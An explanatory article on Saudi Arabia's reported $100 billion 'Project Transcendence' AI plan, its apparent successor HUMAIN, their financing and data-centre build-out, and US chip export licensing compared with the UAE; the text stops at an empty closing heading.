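# Project Transcendence: Saudi Arabia's reported $100 billion AI plan and what followed it

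## What Bloomberg reported in November 2024

Project Transcendence is the reported name of a Saudi Arabian plan for a state-backed artificial intelligence (AI) venture with as much as $100 billion behind it. Public knowledge of the plan rests on one Bloomberg report, *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub*, by Nair, Martin and Ludlow. Wallstreetcn's *Saudi Arabia is brewing a $100 billion AI project* (2024) dates the report to 6 November 2024, US Eastern Time, and Asian outlets such as The Edge Malaysia (2024) carried it the next day. Bloomberg's sources withheld their names because the plans were not yet public, and the Saudi government did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Six months after the report, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched HUMAIN, an AI company with much the same remit.

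That fund is the Public Investment Fund (PIF). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chairs it. Its assets grew from $150 billion in 2015 to more than $900 billion at the end of 2025, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). PIF is the main investor in Vision 2030, the programme the kingdom began in 2016 to make its economy less dependent on oil.

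AI appeals to oil states partly because it uses so much energy. Training and running AI models takes processing power, or compute, and most of it comes from chips called GPUs, which are housed by the thousand in data centres. Operators seldom publish chip counts, so the industry usually describes a data centre by the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts. One megawatt runs roughly several hundred leading AI chips, after allowing for cooling and networking. *Beyond oil* (Soliman, 2024), a Middle East Institute analysis, described Saudi Arabia and its neighbours using their surplus energy to power data centres, which in turn attract companies like Google and Microsoft. The kingdom started from a small base. *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026), from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), put national data-centre capacity at 68 megawatts in 2021 and more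 than 467 in the first quarter of 2026. Those figures include data centres that do no AI work.

### The claims in the report

Nair and colleagues reported backing of "as much as" $100 billion, and later in the article gave their sources' range for the eventual investment as $50 billion to $100 billion. The report includes no timetable for the money and no breakdown between PIF's own cash, borrowing and partners' capital, so it is hard to treat the figure as a budget. MEED's *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024) compared the plan with a partnership between the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners and Microsoft, which also aimed to raise up to $100 billion, for data centres and their power supply.

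The money would go into data centres, start-ups and other infrastructure. The entity would also recruit talent from abroad and encourage technology companies to put resources into the kingdom. It would partner with large, established technology companies, and the Saudis would offer them infrastructure and capital. One source said that several government bodies might eventually take part, and that the project should narrow the kingdom's gap with the United States and China in AI expertise. Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* suggested that the remark about government bodies might mean Riyadh planned to bring its existing AI organisations together, though Bloomberg's sources did not say this.

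People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Saudi officials wanted a national champion at least as big as G42, Abu Dhabi's state-linked AI company. A national champion is a company that the state backs to lead an industry at home and compete abroad. The sources were recounting what officials had told others. The claim included no measure of size, and comparisons by revenue, staff and compute would give different results.

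The goal of becoming a top-15 country in AI predates the plan. Bloomberg attributed it to Vision 2030, under which the kingdom would adopt AI at home for the rest of the decade and start exporting it in 2030. MCIT reported in August 2026 that Saudi Arabia ranked 14th in the Global AI Index. Bloomberg did not specify which ranking the goal referred to, but if it was this one, the kingdom has met the goal early.

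In late October 2024, delegates at the Future Investment Initiative, PIF's annual conference in Riyadh, were trading rumours of a new PIF company with $100 billion and a mandate like G42's. When Bloomberg reported on the plan afterwards, Middle East AI News wrote that it had "confirmed" some details. That word is too strong, because the rumours and the report may have come from the same few people, and no official had spoken on the record.

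### Alat as the model and as a test

Bloomberg's sources said the new entity would have a structure similar to that of Alat, a manufacturing company that PIF founded in February 2024 with a stated $100 billion. The crown prince also chairs Alat. Alat co-invests with foreign companies, putting money into the company or a joint venture in return for a factory or headquarters in Saudi Arabia. In its largest known deal, Alat invested $2 billion in Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, which agreed to place its regional headquarters in Riyadh and open a computer plant there. Bloomberg's sources described a similar arrangement for Project Transcendence, with data centres instead of factories.

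Alat is almost three years old, so its record gives some idea of how well a $100 billion headline figure predicts spending. The company does not appear to have published a total. Besides the Lenovo money, *Building an AI Oasis*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, counted early commitments of up to $200 million and $150 million. Together, these deals add up to about $2.35 billion, or a little over 2% of the headline figure, excluding the stake Alat bought in the German lift maker TK Elevator. The true total could be well above that, because Alat has announced other ventures without a price.

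*Saudi’s $100 billion electronics fund removes head, drops chip ambitions* (Martin, 2026) reported in April 2026, citing unnamed sources, that PIF had dismissed Alat's chief executive, the former Dell executive Amit Midha, earlier that year and that Alat had given up its plans to make semiconductors. At the launch Midha had promised a semiconductor investment within 2024, but several attempts to bring chip plants to the kingdom failed. Martin's sources blamed competition from governments in Asia, Europe and the United States that were rushing to build their own factories. A chip plant typically costs tens of billions of dollars and often needs large subsidies, and Riyadh was by then reviewing its spending. Alat laid off some staff and reassigned the semiconductor team. A spokesperson confirmed that Muhammad Aldawood, PIF's head of industrials and mining, was acting chief executive, and said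 the company's operations and strategic direction remained "firmly in place".

The factories have progressed further than the chip plans ever did. Lenovo and Alat broke ground in Riyadh in February 2025, and production is due to start at the end of 2026, according to Hommadi's *Lenovo set to begin Saudi production in late 2026* (2026). TradeArabia's *TKE Alat breaks ground on Dammam elevator manufacturing plant* (2026) reports that the joint venture with TK Elevator broke ground on its plant in June 2026. Factories take years to build, so Alat's spending may come late. Even so, anyone who treated the $100 billion as a forecast in February 2024 would have been far off about the pace of spending and wrong about the chips.

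According to Martin, Alat was moving resources meant for semiconductors to a newer plan to make the kingdom a global data-centre hub. Some of Alat's $100 billion may therefore go to the kind of project that Bloomberg's sources had in mind for a separate $100 billion, so adding the two figures together could count the same money twice.

### PIF's other AI fund and its tighter budget

This was the second large Saudi AI plan of 2024 to reach the press through unnamed sources. In March, The New York Times reported that the kingdom planned a fund of about $40 billion for AI. *Saudi Arabia to create $40bn AI fund* (Bhat, 2024) and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia plans $40bn push into artificial intelligence, NYT reports* (2024) both relayed that PIF representatives had discussed a partnership with the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other financiers. According to the Times article,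 which Business Standard republished, Saudi representatives told potential partners that they wanted to back chip makers and data centres, and had even considered starting AI companies of their own. Two of the sources expected the effort to start in the second half of 2024. MEED noted that the government held its Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September without launching the fund. In November, Nair and colleagues treated the fund as separate from Project Transcendence and described the March talks as early.

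They also gave a reason to doubt that the larger sum would materialise. Neom, the crown prince's development in the north-west, faced funding cutbacks as the kingdom projected years of budget deficits. A fuller copy of the Bloomberg text, which the investment blog Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted as *Saudis Plan $100 Billion AI Powerhouse to Rival UAE Tech Hub*, adds that labour shortages and supply problems were delaying dozens of developments. Finance Minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan had said in October that the government was recalibrating some Vision 2030 plans to keep the economy from overheating.

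The finance ministry originally forecast a deficit of 165.4 billion riyals ($44 billion) for 2026. It now expects 245 billion riyals (about $65 billion) and has budgeted for a deficit of 190.56 billion in 2027, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026). Alice Gower of the consultancy Azure Strategy told the German broadcaster DW that oil prices had been too low to fund the programme while government spending stayed high. The Iran war, which broke out in late February 2026, strained Gulf finances further. But PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, said the fund had begun reassessing its priorities before the war, according to the law firm Steptoe.

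PIF's current strategy, which its board approved in April 2026, allocates about 80% of the portfolio to domestic investments and limits the foreign share to 20%, down from a peak of 30% (The National, 2026). PIF (2026) divided its holdings into three portfolios. One of them, the Vision Portfolio, is to develop six domestic "ecosystems": tourism and entertainment; urban development; advanced manufacturing and innovation; industry and logistics; clean energy and water; and Neom. AI is not one of the six, although Al-Rumayyan listed it among the strategic sectors in which PIF had invested. Two months earlier, sources had described to Reuters a strategy built around industry, AI and tourism (*Saudi Arabia wealth fund set to announce strategy revamp, sources say*, The New Arab, 2026).

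According to the same announcement, PIF put more than $199 billion into new projects in Saudi Arabia from 2021 to 2025, or about $40 billion a year across all sectors. A $100 billion AI company funded by PIF alone would equal two and a half years of that spending. The fund's net profit for 2025 was $17 billion.

AI seems to be gaining priority relative to the older giant projects within the tighter budget. Al-Rumayyan cited AI as one reason for the reassessment and denied that PIF had cancelled anything at Neom. He no longer thought it essential to have The Line, Neom's planned 170-kilometre city, by 2030, but insisted on Oxagon, Neom's industrial complex. In September, MEED's *Saudi Arabia redirects towards AI* (2026) interpreted a groundbreaking at Oxagon as a sign that the kingdom's spending was heading towards AI.

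### The Google Cloud hub

On 30 October 2024, a week before the Bloomberg report, PIF and Google Cloud (2024) announced at the Riyadh conference that they had signed a deal for an AI hub near Dammam, in the Eastern Province. Google would install GPUs and its own AI chips, called TPUs, and the partners would research Arabic-language models together and run training programmes. The deal still needed regulatory approval. The National (2024) noted that Google had not disclosed how much would be invested in the hub, when construction would begin or when it would open.

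At the top of the press release, Google said the hub would raise Saudi GDP by $71 billion over eight years, or about $9 billion a year. Lower down, it said only that the hub "could add" that total, citing "preliminary research" by the consultancy Access Partnership. Google Cloud, one of the sellers, had commissioned the research. The figure is an estimate of the economic activity that might follow from the hub, not of how much anyone would invest.

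Soliman explained that PIF would pay for an enlarged data centre, Google would run it, and the two would market Google's AI services together in the region. Google would not hand over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and would probably keep full operational control. Saudi Arabia would gain computing capacity at home and a commercial partner, but not its own model or AI developer. The deal alone would therefore not create the champion that Bloomberg's sources described.

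Several of those sources said that the hub might be the starting point for a broader initiative, and one told Nair and colleagues that the two companies planned to invest between $5 billion and $10 billion. Both remarks held up fairly well. On 13 May 2025, the day after HUMAIN's launch, Google Cloud (2025) announced that it and PIF would jointly invest $10 billion in the hub, the top of the reported range, and would launch it with HUMAIN. The sources were evidently close to the Google negotiations, which makes the rest of what they said somewhat more credible but does not confirm the $100 billion figure.

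By then, instead of the $71 billion for Saudi Arabia, Google was citing another study it had commissioned from Access Partnership, which forecast $35 billion in economic benefit to the United States and support for about 11,000 American jobs by 2040. Ruth Porat, the president of Google and its parent Alphabet, thanked the Trump administration and the Saudi leadership. The announcement did not give each partner's share of the $10 billion, and it described the hub as an expansion of Google's existing cloud region in Dammam.

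That last point makes progress hard to follow from outside. Google Cloud's Dammam region opened in 2023, before the partnership existed. MCIT listed Google Cloud in August 2026 among the companies with operations in the kingdom, but it did not mention the hub, and the older site alone would have justified the entry. Google and PIF have announced the funding and the partner, but it remains unclear whether any of the new capacity is running.

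### From "planning" to "announced"

Bloomberg used the word "planning", and MEED kept it, along with "as much as" and the attribution. Other outlets were less careful. Verdict, a British technology site, wrote that Saudi Arabia "has announced plans", though there had been no announcement and the same sentence credited Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The Moroccan site 7news wrote that the kingdom had announced plans "to invest a staggering $100 billion", which presented the upper limit as a commitment, and attributed this to local media. Wallstreetcn's article has "up to $100 billion", but the automated summary above it omits "up to".

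Alat's funding added to the confusion. *Building an AI Oasis* opens with the statement that the kingdom "has allocated $100 billion to invest in AI and other technologies". That money was Alat's, and it was for technology in general. A reader who sees the sentence alongside a headline about Project Transcendence could easily conclude that Riyadh had set aside the full sum for AI.

No known official Saudi document uses the name Project Transcendence. It does not appear in PIF's announcement of its 2026–2030 strategy, MCIT's survey of the kingdom's digital investments, or the two press releases on the Google hub. It may have been a working title that PIF dropped before making the plan public.

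## HUMAIN, the company launched in May 2025

HUMAIN is probably what became of Project Transcendence, though no Saudi official appears to have said so publicly. The evidence is mostly that the company has the backer, the remit and the kind of partners that Bloomberg's sources described six months before its launch.

### How closely the company fits the plan

The crown prince announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. According to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), the fund owned the company and the crown prince chaired it. HUMAIN would offer data centres, cloud services, AI models and finished AI products, including a large language model for Arabic. It would also buy hardware and "streamline various data center initiatives", which suggests PIF wanted to merge existing projects as well as start new ones.

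Most of this fits the November 2024 report. At launch HUMAIN had the same owner and chairman as Alat, the company that Bloomberg's sources had named as a model for the project. The sources also expected data centres, partnerships with large technology companies and money for start-ups. HUMAIN is building data centres and has deals with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Qualcomm. In February 2026 it put $3 billion into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*. One of Bloomberg's sources thought that several government bodies might eventually take part, and the state oil company Saudi Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN. The Arabic AI model fits less well, because in 2024 that work belonged to the Google Cloud hub.

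The $100 billion reported for Project Transcendence does not appear in PIF's launch release for HUMAIN, which gives no figure for the company's capital. OODA Loop's *Saudi Arabia launches AI venture Humain ahead of Donald Trump visit* called the company a "multibillion-dollar entity" without giving a specific amount.

The best-documented link between Project Transcendence and HUMAIN is the Google hub. Bloomberg's sources had linked the hub to the broader plan, and HUMAIN later became the hub's launch partner. Other links are inferred from similarities between the two. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government that wanted an AI champion in 2025 would have given it data centres, an Arabic model and American partners whether or not an earlier plan existed. PIF may have renamed Project Transcendence, shrunk it, or folded it into something already under way.

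HUMAIN is an operating company, not a fund with a fixed amount of capital. It rents out computing power, sells AI services and borrows against its customers' contracts, so how large it becomes depends on how much capacity it can sell. It also took people from elsewhere in the state. Converge Digest noted at the launch that HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco's technology arm, Aramco Digital. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain* listed the government's AI agency, SDAIA, among the company's presumed partners.

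### Where the money comes from

PIF does not appear to have published how much it initially invested in HUMAIN. HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI suggests that PIF contributed billions, but HUMAIN could have borrowed some of the $3 billion.

More is public about Aramco's share. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Aramco would take a "significant" minority stake, and Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) reported that Aramco had "acquired" one. But the October document was a non-binding term sheet, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). The deal closed a year later, on 1 November 2026, the date of Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). According to the joint press release, reprinted in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN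 with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. PIF keeps 51%.

Aramco paid for its 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion and assets that neither side has priced. The $2.6 billion alone implies a value of $5.3 billion for the whole company, so the true figure should be higher. The Saudi state controls both shareholders, so they may not have bargained as unrelated parties would.

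A week later HUMAIN signed its first loans from the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender known as Infra. The Peninsula's *Saudi's Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* (2026) had reported a January framework between the two for up to $1.2 billion and up to 250 megawatts. That framework was non-binding, so the headline's "secures" was again premature. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) puts the agreements signed in November at $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a blog post, breaks this down into up to $293 million for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts and up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections. Neither party has disclosed how much HUMAIN has drawn.

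HUMAIN is still planning two larger funds. It wants to raise $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for data centres. Middle East AI News (2026) reported that this fund would help pay for 250 megawatts of capacity that HUMAIN is building with the Riyadh technology firm Al Moammar Information Systems. It also plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion by the end of 2026. Amin told Martin that the venture fund would back only companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to bring staff to the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman, the analyst who had explained the Google deal, called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper" in an interview for Hancock (2026), *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*.

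According to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025), HUMAIN signed a $3 billion agreement in October 2025 with AirTrunk, a developer that Blackstone backs, for a data-centre campus. A year later Amin spoke of a $3 billion commitment from Blackstone, which is probably the same $3 billion.

Aramco's cash and the Infra loans come to about $3.3 billion, or 3% of the $100 billion in the Bloomberg report. Adding Blackstone and both planned funds brings the total to nearly $19 billion. PIF's undisclosed contribution would raise it further, perhaps by a lot. But over half of the $19 billion is a venture fund that does not exist yet and would invest worldwide.

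HUMAIN deliberately relies on outside financing. Amin wants shareholders to supply 30% of the financing and third parties 70%, and said in September that the company was getting close. He also aims to list HUMAIN in Riyadh and New York by 2029, though Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) found no definite timetable or offering size. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF had said explicitly that it wanted its companies to draw less on the state. He added that a 2029 listing would be awkwardly timed because HUMAIN would be selling shares in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still ahead.

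### What the build-out would cost

In Martin (2026), *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, Amin put the industry's usual building cost at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) that HUMAIN plans by 2030 would cost $33 billion to $36 billion. HUMAIN's own projects have roughly similar costs per megawatt. According to Nexithon Technologies, the Al Moammar contract is worth more than 8.77 billion riyals for 250 megawatts, or about $9.4 million per megawatt. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated that 100 megawatts at Al-Saad would cost $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt.

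These figures seem to cover buildings, power and cooling but not chips. The GPU loan from Infra works out at another $11.7 million per megawatt, and the chips could cost more because the loan may not cover their full price. At that rate, 3 gigawatts would need at least $35 billion of GPUs, and the whole build-out would cost around $70 billion. That is within the $50 billion to $100 billion range Bloomberg's sources gave. Some of that money would come from outside Saudi Arabia. Amin said the largest cloud companies buy their own GPUs when HUMAIN builds to order for them.

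Alvarez & Marsal gives a lower estimate for the entire kingdom. It expects AI and cloud expansion by 2030 to need up to $42 billion in project capital, $32 billion of it debt, if operators deliver about half of the capacity they have announced. All the owners together, including private and foreign ones, would put in the remaining $10 billion or so.

### Targets and running capacity

HUMAIN's stated target for 2030 varies by source. In September 2026 Hancock reported 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, while Aramco's press release in November gave 3 gigawatts by 2030. The higher figure does not appear to be an increase that came with Aramco's money, because Amin was already using it on 7 September, two days before Hancock's article, and he told Martin that same month that HUMAIN was not increasing its building plans.

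HUMAIN does not seem to have explained the gap between 1.9 and 3 gigawatts. The smaller figure might count only computing equipment and the larger one the whole site, but cooling and other overheads would then have to add 58%, and Infra aims for 40% or less in its lending criteria. Another possibility is that the larger figure includes data centres that HUMAIN builds for others.

The share of the kingdom's 467 megawatts of data-centre capacity that HUMAIN runs is not public. The HUMAIN site most clearly in operation uses AMD chips and Cisco networking. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the system was serving customers by September but does not give its size.

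Other projects are at very different stages.

| Project | Size | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AMD and Cisco, current system | Not given | Running |
| AMD and Cisco, next phase | Up to 250 MW | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Nvidia B300 chips | 14 MW | Installation due to start in late 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin chips | 70 MW | Planned for mid-2027, awaiting final agreements |
| Al Moammar data centres | 250 MW | Contracted |
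| Oxagon, first buildings | 100 MW | Construction has begun |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW | Out to tender in October 2026 |
| xAI data centre | 500 MW | Agreement announced in November 2025 |
| Amazon "AI Zone", Riyadh | 150,000 Nvidia chips | Announced in November 2025 |
| Qualcomm chips | 200 MW | Announced in October 2025 for 2026 |

The rows can't be added together because some of the chips will go into buildings listed separately. Buildings under contract or construction total 350 megawatts, which is 18% of the 1.9-gigawatt target and 12% of the 3-gigawatt one. AirTrunk's campus would add to that total once its size is published.

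MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the 100 megawatts at Oxagon as the start of a 1.5-gigawatt campus. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) reported that HUMAIN has also picked a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6-gigawatt campus, but on an "early contractor involvement" basis. This means the contractor helps with the design before the parties settle the final scope and price, so the award does not commit anyone to building 6 gigawatts.

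Amin told Martin that his "entire capacity is sold before it's deployed". But for Oxagon, Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes only a preliminary framework under which Nebius, which rents out AI computing, would take up to half of the first 100 megawatts. If Amin counts that as sold, some of his other sales may be just as tentative.

The American projects are harder to assess. Fortune (2025) reported that HUMAIN had signed the xAI deal and that Nvidia would supply the chips. Martin still listed xAI among HUMAIN's partners in September 2026 but did not mention any construction. Amazon's AI Zone with HUMAIN is separate from its ordinary cloud region in the kingdom, so the opening of the region would not mean that the AI Zone was running. Amazon announced the region in March 2024, before HUMAIN existed. Combs (2026), in *Saudi Arabia expands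 AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, reported that it was ready to launch this year, and ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026) gave the date as December and the investment as $5.3 billion.

### From megawatts to chips

The October 2026 Nvidia plan is unusual in giving both power capacity and chip count. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) put it at 84 megawatts for about 27,000 GPUs, or 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. That figure includes the processors, memory and networking around each GPU, and perhaps some cooling. It rises with newer chips, from 2.3 kilowatts per GPU in the B300 phase to 3.3 in the Vera Rubin phase.

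At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, 1.9 gigawatts would power roughly 610,000 GPUs and 3 gigawatts about 960,000. In November 2025, HUMAIN announced a plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, but the plan covered sites in the United States as well as Saudi Arabia.

At 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per chip, the range calculated from the figures for the two phases, the AI Zone's 150,000 chips would need 350 to 500 megawatts. Near the top of that range, the project would use about as much power as the combined capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026.

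An unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 84 megawatts, or about 15,000 of the 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). HUMAIN's own cloud service would get the other 6,000. By comparison, Amin said the company used about 4,000 GPUs to create Allam, its Arabic model, and he does not think anyone in the Middle East has yet built a frontier model. HUMAIN's strategy for now is to host other developers' open models while it improves its own.

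### Power, land, heat and water

In October 2025 Amin told the Riyadh conference that HUMAIN could offer customers plenty of land, good network links and cheap, dependable energy, Semafor reported. HUMAIN has since reported more than 200 plots for possible data centres, and Martin wrote that the energy ministry had committed 16 gigawatts of power to the company. That would be ample even for the 2034 target of 6 gigawatts of computing equipment, which would draw 8.4 gigawatts with 40% added for cooling and other overheads.

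Amin also said that computing in HUMAIN's data centres costs customers about 30% less than elsewhere. Cheap electricity can explain only part of that discount. With the same 40% overhead, one megawatt of equipment uses about 12,300 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost $0.6 million at an illustrative price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the cost of $11.7 million of GPUs over five years and an $11.5 million building over twenty adds $2.9 million a year. Electricity is then about 17% of the total, so even free power would not make the service 30% cheaper. The rest would have to come from cheaper construction, cheaper finance or lower profit margins.

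To supply 3 gigawatts of equipment, plus overheads, from solar power, HUMAIN would need 14 to 17 gigawatts of panels covering around 300 square kilometres. This assumes that desert solar farms average perhaps 25% to 30% of their rated output over a year. Saudi Arabia has enough land, but data centres run all night, so HUMAIN would also need batteries or gas-fired plants. Gas is the easier choice because the country already generates much of its electricity that way.

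Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and summer afternoon temperatures in Riyadh regularly pass 40°C. Coolers that rely on outside air work poorly in such weather, so operators must either run chillers, which use more electricity, or evaporate water. Under Infra's criteria, borrowers should aim, on a "best-effort" basis, for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or lower. This is the ratio of a site's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment, so at 1.4 the site uses 40% more electricity than the equipment alone. Nexithon Technologies' list of the criteria includes no limit on water.

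Removing 3 gigawatts of heat from the data centres entirely by evaporation would take roughly 1,250 litres of water a second, or 108,000 cubic metres a day, because evaporating a litre absorbs about 2.4 megajoules. Closed cooling loops with chillers would use far less. Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers and desalinates much of its water. Desalination takes 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so it would add only about 0.5% to the data centres' load. Supplying that energy would be easier than building the desalination plants and, for Riyadh, pipelines from a coast almost 400 kilometres away. Oxagon is on the Red Sea and would not need those pipelines.

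Grid connections are cheap compared with everything else but slow to build. Infra's $373 million power loan is for connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, which works out to about $0.4 million per megawatt. Amin told Martin he was "not worried about grid capacity", but HUMAIN is borrowing more for substations and power lines than for GPUs, probably because it has to order the power equipment years before the customers arrive.

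## American chip licences and the comparison with the UAE

HUMAIN can borrow money for GPUs, but anyone shipping advanced ones to Saudi Arabia needs an export licence from the US Commerce Department. Nvidia and AMD design these chips in the United States and have most of them made in Taiwan. American export law applies even if a chip never enters the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends the law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

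### The rules from 2023 to May 2025

The United States began restricting AI chip sales to China in 2022. A year later it extended the rules to countries including the UAE because officials feared that China would get chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US Mulls Letting UAE Buy Over a Million Leading Nvidia Chips* (2025). The extension relied on existing lists of countries, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in Country Group D:4, which Washington had drawn up to control missile technology. In 2024 the United States added a faster route. ThePrint reported that data centres could apply for "Validated End User" status and then receive chips without a separate licence for each supplier's shipments.

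In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide system of export controls on advanced chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives its effective date as 13 January 2025, with compliance due from 15 May. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with close allies able to buy freely and China and other countries under American arms embargoes able to buy almost nothing. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in the middle tier, where ordinary licences would have allowed each country roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. Vetted data-centre operators could have bought more.

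The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump landed in Riyadh the same day. Saudi Arabia no longer faced a fixed national limit, but its chips still needed a licence under the older requirement for the Gulf.

The UAE got more from Trump's trip than Saudi Arabia did. It signed an AI framework with the US government and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). American officials were considering letting the UAE buy more than a million Nvidia chips, which would need about 3 gigawatts of power. Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN signed commercial deals with Nvidia and AMD, but the Saudi government did not get an AI agreement comparable to the UAE's until November.

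Licences came slowly even for the UAE. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported in October that the first licences, worth several billion dollars, went to American customers such as Oracle. G42 was apparently left waiting. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a spokesperson insisted the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips.

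### The 35,000-chip authorisation

The crown prince visited the White House in November 2025, and the two governments agreed on an AI partnership. Neither government seems to have published the full text. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised HUMAIN and G42 each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. In a Middle East Institute memo of January 2026, Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for deliveries, because AI chips become outdated quickly.

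The 35,000 authorised chips would draw about 109 megawatts at the 3.1 kilowatts per GPU in HUMAIN's latest Nvidia plan, or less than 6% of the company's 1.9-gigawatt target. Soliman's rule of thumb of about 500,000 chips per gigawatt gives only 70 megawatts. The 109-megawatt estimate could double if the department was counting Nvidia's GB300 modules, which hold two GPUs each, but the authorisation would still cover only about 11% of the target.

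The chips would be affordable. At the price implied by HUMAIN's loan from Infra, 109 megawatts of GPUs would cost around $1.3 billion, half of what Aramco is paying in cash for its stake. Earlier the same day, HUMAIN had announced a plan that included 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times as many as the department approved, though those for American sites need no export licence.

HUMAIN's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs may exceed the limit, even though the number of GPUs is below it. The limit is in GB300 equivalents, and about 21,000 of the GPUs are Vera Rubin chips, a later generation more than twice as powerful by Nvidia's figures. If the department counts computing power, the plan comes to at least 48,000 equivalents, and someone will need another licence. The applicant could be the unnamed American customer that is due to use more than half of the capacity.

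No later licence for HUMAIN appears to be public, but there is indirect evidence that it has received some chips. Its AMD system was running by the end of August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. AMD would have needed permission to send the chips, either under the November authorisation or under an unannounced licence.

### The UAE's exemption in July 2026

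On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a list of favoured countries. The UAE was the first Arab country to get this status, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE*. Many reports said the change made AI chips licence-free for the country, but National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) warned that this claim was too broad.

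Country Group A:5 status would normally lift the licence requirement for advanced chips, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps that requirement for the UAE and exempts only certain buyers. These are the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI). State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. The rule sets no limit on how many chips the exempt buyers can import.

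MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but the department said it intended to review licence applications involving MGX favourably. G42 and Core42 are on the list, but their exemption expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also said the UAE had reaffirmed a commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the decision as a reward for the UAE's help in the war.

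Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee pointed to another possible motive. They wrote that four days before Trump's inauguration, investors affiliated with the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, in return for a stake of almost half. The staff counted at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including chip access. The timing raises a fair question about a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the investment led to the chip access. The US government had strategic reasons to favour the UAE during the war, and it has also approved chips for Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

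### Where Saudi Arabia stands now

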